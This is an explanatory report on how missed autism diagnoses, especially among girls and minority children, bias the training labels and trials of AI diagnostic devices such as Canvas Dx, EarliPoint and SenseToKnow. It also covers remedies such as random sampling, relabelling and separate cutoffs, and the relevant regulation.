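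The device's origins make this a real possibility. According to *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, Cognoa's early research looked for the few test items that best reproduced a classification. Seven of the 93 items on the ADI-R, the interview with parents, were enough for 99.9% accuracy, and at most ten of the 29 items on the ADOS were enough for 97%. A method like this favours items that work well for the children who make up most of the records. If those children were mostly boys, it could discard a question that is particularly informative about girls.

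Cognoa's researchers later added advice from autism experts and tested new versions over seven years. They also excluded children from the trial if their records had been used for training. The trial therefore gives a fair estimate of how the finished device performs on children like those who took part, despite any faults in the training data.

### How Canvas Dx may change

In April 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared a plan that lets Cognoa update Canvas Dx without a new application for each change. The company may change the thresholds, retrain the model on new data and add questions. Cognoa did no new clinical testing for this clearance. The public summary says that better thresholds could give more children a result without lowering the predictive values, but it doesn't mention checking those values separately for girls or for any racial group.

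Retraining could make the device fairer if the new data include more girls whom specialists have carefully assessed, but the summary doesn't specify who diagnoses the children in those data. If doctors see the device's output before diagnosing a child, their diagnosis is not independent of it.

In *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025), seven primary care doctors in Missouri used Canvas Dx with 80 children, 24 of them girls. The device gave a result for 42 children, and all 42 results matched the doctor's diagnosis. But the doctors could see the device's output when they made their diagnoses, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The diagnoses would also be poor training labels, because the device would partly be trained on its own output.

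### How EarliPoint works

EarliPoint, from EarliTec Diagnostics, uses a camera to track where a child looks while watching short videos of other children playing and talking. Software compares the child's gaze with that of autistic and non-autistic children and calculates a score.

Jones, Klaiman and colleagues (2023) built the scoring from data on 719 toddlers, as described in *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement*. They first found moments when most non-autistic toddlers were looking at the same place, such as a speaker's face. They then picked out the moments when most autistic toddlers were looking somewhere else.

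Experts assessed every toddler on the same day as the eye tracking, without seeing its results. Unlike Canvas Dx, EarliPoint therefore had new expert labels for both training and testing, and no child counted as non-autistic just because nobody had assessed them. But some assessments were more thorough than others, because each child's history and screening scores determined which further tests the experts used. Of the 386 toddlers they judged not autistic, 151 never had an ADOS-2, the most detailed observation. A toddler with subtle signs could have passed the early steps and never been given one.

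Of the 333 autistic toddlers, 70 (21%) were girls. If autistic girls look away at different moments from autistic boys, a rule based on what most autistic toddlers do will mainly select the moments when boys look away. The non-autistic toddlers who set the standard for ordinary looking were also a narrow group. About 73% were white and 5% Black, and at least 78% of their mothers had a bachelor's degree. Earlier research found that genes strongly influence looking patterns, and nobody has shown that the patterns differ enough between these groups to affect the score.

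The researchers then fixed the scoring and tried it on another 370 children. The device had a sensitivity of 80.6% and a specificity of 82.3%, with no significant difference between the sexes. This test included 42 autistic girls. If the device had found 34 of them, its true sensitivity for girls could plausibly be from about 67% to 90%, so the test could have missed a moderate gap between the sexes.

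### When the experts are unsure

EarliPoint's main trial took place at six American specialist centres. *Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis* (2023) reports its results for 475 children aged 16 to 30 months, including 37 Black and 68 Hispanic children. Eye tracking failed for another 24 who enrolled. Expert clinicians rated how certain they were of each diagnosis. The figures for uncertain cases come from the 2022 FDA summary, also on Innolitics.

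| Toddlers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 475 | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| The 335 whose diagnosis was certain | 78.0% | 85.4% |
| The 140 whose diagnosis was uncertain | 56.3% | 68.1% |

Companies and reporters usually quote the middle row. The bottom row matters more for children whose autism is missed, because a girl who shows few outward signs is likely to leave an expert unsure. When the experts were unsure about a toddler, the device agreed with them only somewhat more often than it would have by guessing. Either the device or the experts may have been wrong about these children, and we can't tell which from a trial that uses the experts as its reference standard.

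Neither the trial's abstract nor the FDA's summary gives accuracy by sex or race. The FDA does say there was evidence of differences by sex and by race or ethnicity, "like the CanvasDx device study". Since the Canvas Dx researchers reported no such differences, the word "no" may be missing from its sentence.

The Transmitter's *Tablet-based tool to spot autism validated in two studies* (2023) reports that EarliPoint showed no bias, whereas the experts diagnosed autism more often in Black children than in white children, and more often in Hispanic children than in others. The Black children who were referred may again have had more obvious signs, so the experts were not necessarily biased.

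If the experts were biased, equal agreement with them would not make the device fair. Suppose they diagnose 60% of one group and 40% of another. A device with 71% sensitivity and 81% specificity in both groups would flag about 50% of the first and 40% of the second. It would reproduce about half of the gap in the experts' diagnoses, whether or not that gap was correct. If it flagged the same share of each group, it would have to disagree with the experts more often in at least one of them.

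### EarliPoint outside specialist centres

The FDA cleared EarliPoint in 2022 for specialist centres only. It dropped that restriction in March 2025, so any qualified clinician can now use the device with a child who has raised concern (FDA, 2025). The company supplied no new trial data for the change. Children at an ordinary clinic may have milder or less typical signs than those at a specialist centre, so the trial's results may not apply to them.

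A second trial, of children aged two and a half to seven, led the FDA (2026) to clear the device for children up to their eighth birthday. The sensitivity was 77.1% and the specificity 78.6%, according to the summary reproduced in Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026). These figures leave out 112 children whose diagnosis was uncertain and 108 whose scores fell in a new "borderline" range.

Experts were certain that 244 of the children were autistic. EarliPoint flagged 155 of them (64%), classified 43 as borderline and cleared 46. Canvas Dx rarely clears an autistic child, but it often gives no result. EarliPoint gives a result more often but also clears more autistic children by mistake. Being wrongly cleared could do more harm to a girl whose parents already struggle to have their concerns taken seriously.

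The summary gives no results by sex for the trial of older children. They would have been more useful there than in the trial of younger children, because differences between autistic girls and boys seem clearer at school age than in toddlers.

### SenseToKnow

Researchers at Duke University in North Carolina designed SenseToKnow for screening at routine check-ups. A toddler sits on a parent's lap and watches short films on a tablet, whose camera records the child's face. Software measures the child's gaze, facial expressions, head movements and blinking, and detects whether the child turns when called. The child then plays a bubble-popping game, which measures how precisely the child touches the screen.

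Perochon and colleagues tested the app in *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping*, the 2023 study discussed earlier for the app's false alarms among Black toddlers. They recruited 475 toddlers aged 17 to 36 months at check-ups, 49 of whom proved to be autistic. The app identified 43 of the 49 (88%) and correctly classified 81% of the neurotypical toddlers as not autistic, with a positive predictive value of 41%. That value excludes 98 toddlers with other developmental delays, so it would be lower in practice if the app flagged any of them.

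The device's sensitivity was similar across groups, but the estimates are imprecise. It identified 10 of 11 autistic girls and 10 of 11 autistic Black toddlers, and each result is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 59% to nearly 100%.

### Recruiting at check-ups or through referrals

A child can enter a referral-based trial only after somebody has become concerned. At a check-up, researchers can also invite children about whom nobody is worried. This changed who took part, but not the share of girls among the autistic children:

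| | Canvas Dx trial | EarliPoint's test on 370 children | SenseToKnow trial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How children joined | Concern about development | Advertisements, specialist clinics and paediatricians; concern about autism sought | Routine check-ups |
| Girls among all the children | 36% | 32% | 43% |
| Girls among the autistic children | 20% (of those with a result) | 23% | 22% |

One explanation is that three or four boys for every girl is close to the true ratio among toddlers with visible autism. Another is that the SenseToKnow study enrolled toddlers whether or not anyone was concerned about them, but still relied on concern to decide whom to assess for a diagnosis. Specialists assessed only toddlers who had screened positive on the M-CHAT or whose parents or doctor had raised a concern. The study generally counted the others as neurotypical, so if the app flagged an autistic girl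 among them, it would record a false positive.

Neither approach fully solves the problem. In the referral-based trials, specialists judged every child who finished, but all of these children had already raised concern. The check-up study reached other children too, but specialists did not examine most of them. An ideal trial would recruit at check-ups and fully assess a random sample of the toddlers who raised no concern. This would be expensive, because perhaps one or two in a hundred of them would turn out to be autistic.

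The difference matters because equal accuracy among referred children can hide unequal results in the population. The share of autistic children whom a device finds is

share found = share who reach it × share who get a result × sensitivity among those with a result.

In the Canvas Dx trial, the last two terms were 64 of 122 and 63 of 64, which multiply to 52%. Suppose those figures held for both sexes, but parents and doctors became concerned about 80% of autistic boys and 60% of autistic girls. Canvas Dx would then identify 41% of all autistic boys and 31% of all autistic girls, but the trial would show no difference between the sexes.

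Girls made up 29.1% of the children in a later analysis of 254 Canvas Dx prescriptions in ordinary use, compared with 36% in the trial. The two groups of children came from different places, so this is only weak evidence that doctors prescribe the device less readily for girls.

### Do the devices narrow the gaps?

Megerian and colleagues call the similar results across groups preliminary evidence that Canvas Dx could reduce known inequalities in diagnosis. Jones, who helped develop EarliPoint, told The Transmitter that most families, especially disadvantaged ones, lack access to an expert. A device that a local clinic can use might help these families most.

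Sohl and colleagues' Missouri study gives this argument some support. Children were diagnosed an average of 39 days after enrolling, while nearby specialist centres typically had waits of 180 to 264 days for a first appointment. Families also travelled about 45 miles less. About 61% of the children who finished were on Medicaid, so the benefit reached poorer families, although nearly 88% of the parents were white.

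It's unclear how much of the time saved was due to the device, because the study compared the doctors with specialist waiting lists, not with similar doctors working without the device. The doctors had already trained to diagnose autism themselves, and had previously used a 20-minute observation where they now used Canvas Dx. For the half of the children who got no result from the device, the doctors relied on their own training. Four of the seven doctors said they were unlikely to recommend the device in place of further observation in such cases.

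Faster assessment also doesn't necessarily close a gap in age at diagnosis. Suppose parents and teachers notice autism in boys at three and in girls at five, and both then wait nine months for an assessment. A device that cuts the wait to one month helps every child who is referred, but girls are still diagnosed two years later than boys. The gap would narrow only if the device also led adults to notice autism in girls sooner, or if girls had been waiting longer than boys after referral.

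Canvas Dx and EarliPoint are for children who have already raised concern. Lonnie Zwaigenbaum, a paediatrician at the University of Alberta, pointed out in 2023 that researchers had not tested EarliPoint as a screening tool. SenseToKnow could reach children who have not raised concern, but its false alarms might send many more Black families than white families for unnecessary assessments.

Practical barriers can add to the differences. Canvas Dx requires a smartphone, and although it now comes in Spanish as well as English, families who speak neither can't use it. Eye tracking avoids long questionnaires, but according to *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, its accuracy can depend on calibration, the equipment and how well the child cooperates.

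New expert labels can correct a family doctor's missed diagnosis, but not a mistake the experts also make. The specialists in these trials didn't know the device's output, but they knew whether they were assessing a girl or a boy, and the reviewers in the Canvas Dx trial watched the child on video. They may share other clinicians' expectations about how autism looks. Megerian and colleagues note that experienced specialists can be unsure when diagnosing girls.

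The trials also assessed each child only once, before the age at which most autistic girls are diagnosed. A girl who copes well during an assessment at four may be diagnosed at 14, but the trial will still count the device's negative result as correct. Cognoa's researchers have planned a follow-up study to see which children are diagnosed later. It would have to continue into adolescence to be informative about girls.

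## Ways to include missed children in training and testing

To include missed children, researchers can assess some children who have raised no concern. Developers can also change how they label children and how they use a model's score. Each remedy needs information or money that most developers lack, and each could lead clinicians to diagnose children who are not autistic.

### Assessing a random sample

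The most direct remedy is to pick children at random and give each one a full specialist assessment, so that a quiet girl is as likely to enter the data as a disruptive boy. But if 3% of children are autistic, with three autistic boys for every autistic girl, 1,000 assessments will find only about 30 autistic children, seven or eight of them girls. If a model flags six of eight autistic girls, its true sensitivity for girls could be from about 35% to 97%. Finding 100 autistic girls this way would take more than 13,000 assessments.

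Researchers can find more autistic children with the same number of assessments if they screen first. They assess every child who screens positive and a random share of those who screen negative, and then give each child a weight:

weight = 1 / probability that the researchers assess a child with that screening result.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 children are autistic, and a questionnaire flags 500 children, including 150 of the autistic children. Researchers assess all 500 flagged children and a random 500 of the other 9,500.

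| Screening result | Children | Assessed | Autistic children found | Weight | Estimated autistic children |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 500 | 500 | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Negative | 9,500 | 500 | 8 | 19 | 152 |

The 1,000 assessments now find about 158 autistic children instead of 30, but only eight of them are children the questionnaire missed. By chance, the researchers could easily have found three or 14, which would put the estimated number of missed children at 57 or 266. Training a model with these weights would also count each of the eight children 19 times, so one unusual child could heavily influence the model.

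Several studies of autism prevalence have used versions of this design. *Autism spectrum disorder prevalence in Italy* sampled 20% of the children who scored just below a questionnaire's cutoff and weighted the results accordingly. *Exploring the Underdiagnosis and Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Conditions in Beijing* screened 714 children and estimated that 119 per 10,000 were autistic but undiagnosed, with a wide 95% interval of 53 to 265.

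Finding each missed autistic child takes fewer assessments if researchers sample children just below a cutoff rather than everyone who screens negative, because a larger share of the children near the cutoff will be autistic. But this method will miss autistic girls whose parents report hardly any signs.

In *The Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder in School Aged Children*, Carpenter, Boan and colleagues (2017) tried to cover a whole region of South Carolina. They screened children through 123 of its 127 elementary schools and invited those at risk, plus some who scored below the threshold, for a full assessment. They assessed 292 children and judged 52 autistic, 16 of whom had no earlier autism diagnosis. After weighting, they estimated that 3.62% of the children were autistic.

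The study found missed children, but it didn't narrow the usual gaps by sex and race. It estimated that there were 6.77 autistic boys for every autistic girl, and that 3.92% of white children and 2.52% of Black children were autistic. Neither comparison is precise, because the study found only 52 autistic children, perhaps seven of them girls. Random sampling means that nobody has to raise a concern before a child is assessed, but it doesn't remove any bias in the assessment, and the questionnaire and the ADOS-2 may also have missed some girls.

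Refusals are another weakness. About 48% of eligible children took part in the South Carolina screening, and 41.5% of those invited for an assessment completed it. Weighting can correct for known differences between families who take part and those who don't, such as race, but not for unknown ones, for example if parents who already suspect autism are keener to accept.

The estimates that 0.7% to 1.0% of adults in England are autistic came from the Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey, which samples people at random and examines some of them more closely. In May 2026 NHS England withdrew the autism chapter of the latest survey because of a processing error, and its *Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey* page now lists the autism findings from every earlier round as withdrawn too. Until NHS England publishes corrected figures, nobody can use these estimates to judge whether English clinicians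 diagnose too few or too many people.

### Screening every child

Universal screening can find missed children on a larger scale, because everyone gets a questionnaire and only some need a specialist. In *Effectiveness of Screening in Early Intervention Settings to Improve Diagnosis of Autism*, Sheldrick, Carter and colleagues (2022) tested a version of it at Massachusetts early intervention agencies, which support children under three with developmental delays. Three agencies in Boston introduced screening, and nine others that served similar families did not.

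The screening had three stages, according to NIMH's *Multistage Autism Screening in Early Intervention Settings May Reduce Disparities*. Staff first gave parents two questionnaires and then observed the child with a short screening tool. If the child screened positive, or the parents or staff were still worried, a psychologist did a full evaluation. The materials were in English and Spanish, and some staff spoke Spanish.

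The researchers used records of 33,326 children to compare the change in diagnoses at the three agencies with the change at the other nine. Screening raised the rate of new autism diagnoses to an estimated 1.6 times what it would otherwise have been, and to 2.6 times among Spanish-speaking families. Those families had 15.4 extra diagnoses per 1,000 children every three months, compared with 6.9 among other families.

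Girls benefited much less than boys. The rate rose to 1.8 times its expected level among boys but only 1.1 times among girls, and the interval for girls (0.6 to 1.7) is consistent with no change. Boys were more likely than girls to be screened and to screen positive. The programme therefore narrowed a language gap but may have widened the gap between the sexes. The agencies didn't choose at random whether to introduce screening, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

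A randomised trial in Iceland was less encouraging. In *Evaluating screening for autism spectrum disorder using cluster randomization*, Jonsdottir, Saemundsen and colleagues (2024) randomly chose which of 17 health centres around Reykjavik would offer the M-CHAT at the check-up for children aged two and a half. Specialists later diagnosed autism in 54 of 2,531 children (2.1%) at the centres that offered it and 40 of 2,183 (1.8%) at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Children in both groups were about four and a half years old at diagnosis.

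Screening had identified only 18 of the 54 autistic children. Another 11 had screened negative, and 23 had not been screened. Autism was at least as common among the 945 children who weren't screened (2.4%) as among the 1,586 who were (1.8%), so a dataset drawn only from screened children would have left out many autistic children. Only seven of the 54 were girls, compared with nine of the 40 at the other centres. But Iceland already offers young children frequent free check-ups, and screening may help more where fewer children see a doctor.

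"Universal" screening also often fails to reach everyone. According to Zero to Three's *Toward Truly Universal Screening*, children of colour and those who don't speak English are far less likely than white children to be screened in American paediatric clinics, and Black children often need a positive screen before a paediatrician will refer them.

Clinics can close some of these gaps. *Quality Improvement to Eliminate Disparities in Developmental Screening for Patients Needing Interpreters* describes clinics that screened 86% of children whose families needed an interpreter and 92% of other children. Moving everyone to the same electronic process removed the difference. But the share of questionnaires that raised a concern then fell for these families, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the clinics now had fewer false alarms or were missing more children.

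Nurseries may be another good place to screen. In *Universal Autism Screening in Early Learning Programs*, 79 of 80 families agreed to take part, and both a parent and a teacher filled in the M-CHAT for every child. *Examination of the impact of the Get SET Early program* found that the average ages of toddlers in San Diego at screening (17 months), evaluation (20 months) and the start of therapy (23 months) were nearly the same across ethnic groups. This covers only families who took part, but it suggests that differences in delay between ethnic groups are avoidable once a child is in a well-run programme.

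Screening alone doesn't give developers reliable "not autistic" labels, because most programmes never assess the children who screen negative. *Autism Screening in the First Year and Beyond* reduced this problem by using several questionnaires at several ages and inviting any child who screened positive even once for a full evaluation. More than half of the sample had one. The researchers also surveyed families at the end of the study before classifying the remaining children as not autistic.

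### Changing the labels

Researchers can also correct labels by following children for longer. In an Australian programme that checked young children repeatedly, the autism rate was 2.0% between 11 and 30 months, and including children identified at 42 months raised it to 3.3%. Without the repeated checks, the programme would have missed 184 autistic children who had a reassuring result at an earlier visit, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Social Attention and Communication Surveillance–Revised With Preschool Tool*.

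The follow-up would have to last much longer for girls, since new diagnoses among Swedish girls peak at ages 15 to 19. A video of a three-year-old recorded in 2026 might not get its final label until the 2040s, when the device it was meant to train would be obsolete. Developers could save time by using old recordings of people who are now adults, if the families agree. Relabelling also assumes that a girl diagnosed at 16 was already autistic at three, which may be wrong if her difficulties emerged later. Labels can also change the other way, as with six of the 52 autistic children in South Carolina, who had a clear history of autism but no longer had significant symptoms.

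Another option is to train a model to predict a child's autistic traits instead of a diagnosis. With a cutoff of 65 on the Social Responsiveness Scale (SRS), children who score 64 and 66 get opposite labels although they are almost alike. If the model is trained to predict the score, these children have similar training targets, and the training data can include a girl with many traits even if no doctor has assessed her.

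This approach shifts the risk of bias from the diagnosis to the questionnaire. If parents in one group rate the same behaviour more mildly, the model will learn to rate it more mildly too. High SRS scores can also come from ADHD or anxiety, and a doctor still has to decide which children to assess. The approach therefore works best with a measure that researchers have checked item by item for bias, as Burrows's team did for siblings of autistic children.

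A third way to improve labels is to hide each child's sex and race from the experts who make the diagnosis. School psychologists judged otherwise identical descriptions differently when the student's race and gender changed, so hiding these details should remove some bias. This is easy with questionnaire answers and written notes, but hard with video. Experts could instead use transcripts or animated outlines of the child's movements, though they would miss facial expressions and tone of voice.

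Blinding experts to a child's sex wouldn't help a girl who hides her traits during the assessment. It could even harm her, because an expert who knows she is a girl may ask about camouflaging or see that her interest in a singer is unusually intense. A study could test the effect of blinding by telling only some experts the child's sex. If their diagnoses differed, the experts' expectations would be the cause, but the study couldn't show which diagnoses were right.

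Developers can also preserve disagreements between experts in the labels instead of settling them by majority vote. If two of three specialists think a child is autistic, the label could be 0.67 rather than 1. The model would then learn to treat such children as uncertain cases. This takes almost no extra work when several experts have already seen each child, as happened with many of the children in the Canvas Dx trial.

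### Estimating the missing labels

It would be much cheaper to correct the labels by calculation, but the labels don't contain the necessary information. The share of girls with a diagnosis is

recorded rate = true rate × share found.

Diagnosis records alone don't show how many autistic children clinicians missed. If 1% of girls have a diagnosis, it could be that 1% are autistic and clinicians found all of them, that 2% are and clinicians found half, or that 4% are and clinicians found a quarter. The records would be the same in each case, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which is true. A developer also needs either a figure from another source, such as a random sample, or an assumption about whom clinicians miss.

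The method that Chang and Wiens proposed in 2024 relies on such an assumption. It also needs to know which patients had a test, because it treats an untested patient as unknown instead of healthy. Applied to autism, it would work as follows:

1. Train a model on the assessed children only, to get a first estimate of every child's probability of autism.
2. Train a second model to estimate how likely clinicians were to assess each child, given the child's features and group.
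3. Keep the real labels of the assessed children, and give each unassessed child the current estimate as a provisional label, such as 0.5.
4. Retrain the first model on the real and provisional labels together.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

This is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard technique for incomplete data. Step 3 fills in the expected labels, and step 4 finds the model that best fits them. In step 4, the model minimises

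L(Q, p) + Q × L(r, p × t),

where L is a penalty for a poor match, Q is the real or provisional label, p is the model's new estimate, r is the recorded label and t is the estimated chance of an assessment. The first term keeps the new estimate close to the label. The second compares the record with p × t, the chance that a child is both autistic and assessed.

For an unassessed child, the recorded label is 0, so the second term lowers the estimate, and lowers it more if clinicians usually assess similar children. If we ignore other children's effect on the model, one round lowers a provisional label of 0.5 to about 0.37 when clinicians assess 80% of similar children, but only to 0.47 when they assess 20%. This difference offsets the advantage that groups with more testing would otherwise have. If clinicians never assess such children, the estimate stays at 0.5, because the records contain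 no evidence about them.

Chang and Wiens tested the method on simulated patients, so they knew who had the condition. In one setting, where a quarter of the patients were tested, the method's median ranking accuracy was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy. Training only on tested patients gave better accuracy (0.815), but the method more often had smaller gaps between groups at a similar level of accuracy.

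They also used records of 5,301 hospital patients, some of whom had sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), and hid some of the labels. In one setting the method scored 0.620, close to the 0.633 scored by a model trained on all the true labels. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between groups than the method did, though one of them ranked patients worse than chance.

Autism records fit the method's assumptions poorly. The method requires data on which children a specialist assessed, and the records often lack it. It assumes that assessments are always correct, so an autistic girl who was missed because she camouflaged her traits would be treated as definitely not autistic. It also assumes that assessed and unassessed children with the same recorded features are equally likely to be autistic. That fails if clinicians choose whom to assess based partly on something the records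 leave out, such as how worried the mother seemed.

### Separate cutoffs and "no result"

A developer who can't correct the labels can still change the cutoff above which the model flags a child. Suppose again that clinicians find a random 80% of autistic boys and a random 50% of autistic girls, so that a model's scores are 80% of the true probability for boys and 50% for girls. To flag every child with a true probability of at least 0.6, the cutoff should be 0.48 for boys and 0.30 for girls.

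The correction's accuracy depends on the assumption that clinicians find 50% of autistic girls. If they actually find 80%, a cutoff of 0.30 will flag girls whose true probability of autism is as low as 0.375. Using 0.30 for everyone would treat both sexes the same, but it would also lower the cutoff for boys.

Many people would also object to separate cutoffs for girls and boys on the grounds that two children with identical answers should get the same result. The counterargument is that identical answers can mean different things if a questionnaire works differently in girls and boys. The case for separate cutoffs by race is weaker because the categories are so broad. A single cutoff for Asian children would cover both Hmong children in Minnesota, who have a low recorded rate of autism, and other groups with high recorded rates.

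Separate cutoffs may also raise legal problems. A US federal rule issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act prohibits health providers that receive federal money from discriminating by race or sex through decision-support tools. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race or sex and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule doesn't ban all such tools, but a clinic using a different cutoff for Black children would need good evidence to justify it.

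A model can also give no result when a score falls in a middle range, as Canvas Dx does. This is safer than a wrong answer if the family can then see a specialist soon. But it only protects children whose scores fall in that range, and a model trained on data with missed diagnoses can give an autistic child a very low score. In the earlier example, a girl with subtle signs and a 0.7 probability of autism scored 0.14, which most developers would treat as a clear negative.

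Reporting results by group lets doctors see where a model fails, though it doesn't make the model fairer. Developers would need to publish how many autistic girls and how many autistic boys the model flagged, cleared or gave no result for, and do the same by race. These figures are imprecise in small trials. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 60 autistic girls, and the SenseToKnow trial had 11. Finding 60 by assessing children at random would mean assessing about 8,000.

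### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the training and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body under EU device law. Developers must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and try to correct them. They may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to do this, under strict conditions.

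These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as their starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as August 2028. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the rules also don't specify how developers should detect and correct bias. A dataset in which half the children are girls might look representative even if many of the autistic girls in it have the wrong label. The requirement to avoid errors could cover those labels, but a developer may have no way of knowing they are wrong.

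American requirements are less specific. The FDA's rules for autism diagnostic aids don't mention separate results by sex or race. FDA guidance doesn't bind companies, but a draft published in January 2025 recommended that makers of AI devices use data representative of the intended patients and report performance by demographic group.

Neither system requires developers to assess children nobody has raised concerns about. Assessing them could mean sharing sensitive records between many clinics. Han and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which each clinic trains the model on its own computers and shares only the changes to the model. Developers could then train on more varied groups of children without pooling their records, but each clinic's data would still reflect the diagnoses it missed.

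### The risk of labelling too many children

Correcting for missed children can lead a model to flag too many children or too few. Suppose clinicians have diagnosed 50 of 5,000 girls with autism, and a developer who believes they missed half of the autistic girls sets a model to flag 100. If only 60 of the girls are autistic, at least 40 of those flagged are not. If 150 are autistic, the model still misses at least 50. The developer can't tell from the diagnoses how many of the girls are autistic.

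The *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* warns that a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment and hide other conditions or social causes of a person's difficulties. Hits Radio reports that the review also raises the concern that ordinary experiences could be treated as medical problems. A missed diagnosis can do similar harm.

People draw opposite conclusions from the English figures. Patient Safety Learning's *ADHD and autism at risk of over-diagnosis, says government review* (2026) reports that diagnoses now appear to exceed the expected number of cases in some younger age groups. That comparison depends on a reliable estimate of the expected number. The National Autistic Society said there was no evidence of overdiagnosis, but it was responding to the survey figures that NHS England has since withdrawn.

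The newly identified children in South Carolina show why it is hard to determine whether a particular child is autistic. Of the 16, 14 already had another diagnosis, such as ADHD, anxiety or language delay. Earlier clinicians may have mistaken autism for one of these conditions, or the researchers may have made the opposite mistake. A second team could reassess such children without knowing the first team's conclusion, and researchers could follow them to see whether support designed for autistic children helps.

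A specialist can still correct a model's false alarm, because a flag is not a diagnosis. This safeguard is weaker if specialists see the model's answer before reaching their own conclusion, or if they come to expect hidden autism in every anxious girl. It doesn't apply when developers put estimated labels directly into the training data, because no specialist reviews them.

### Who should set the standard

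Researchers can measure how often experts agree and how children fare after a diagnosis, but they can't determine from research alone how strong a child's traits must be to count as autism, because that depends partly on whether it is worse to diagnose too many children or too few. The American Psychiatric Association writes the criteria that most clinicians use, and regulators decide which reference standards to accept when a company tests a device.

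Autistic people and their families can contribute knowledge that these bodies lack. Women diagnosed as adults can describe what they hid as children, and parents from minority communities can point out behaviour that is ordinary at home but looks odd to an examiner. Han and colleagues call on developers to design tools with autistic communities. But those who take part may not represent everyone. People with little speech or an intellectual disability are harder to include, and people with a recent diagnosis may favour broad criteria.

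Diagnostic errors would do less harm if children could get help without a diagnosis. The English review recommends a "needs-led plus diagnosis" system, in which support starts before an assessment and doesn't depend on its result. A model could then identify children who need help with friendships or noise at school.

Disability News Service's *Review dismisses claims of widespread over-diagnosis across mental health, ADHD and autism* (2026) reports mixed reactions to the idea of offering early help from two groups run by people who have used mental health services. The National Survivor User Network supported the idea, but warned that without investment and a real say for people with lived experience, it could further restrict access to care. Recovery in the Bin said it could be "dangerous" to offer early help as a substitute for diagnosis. It pointed out that people applying for personal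 independence payment, a British disability benefit, still have to name their conditions on the form.
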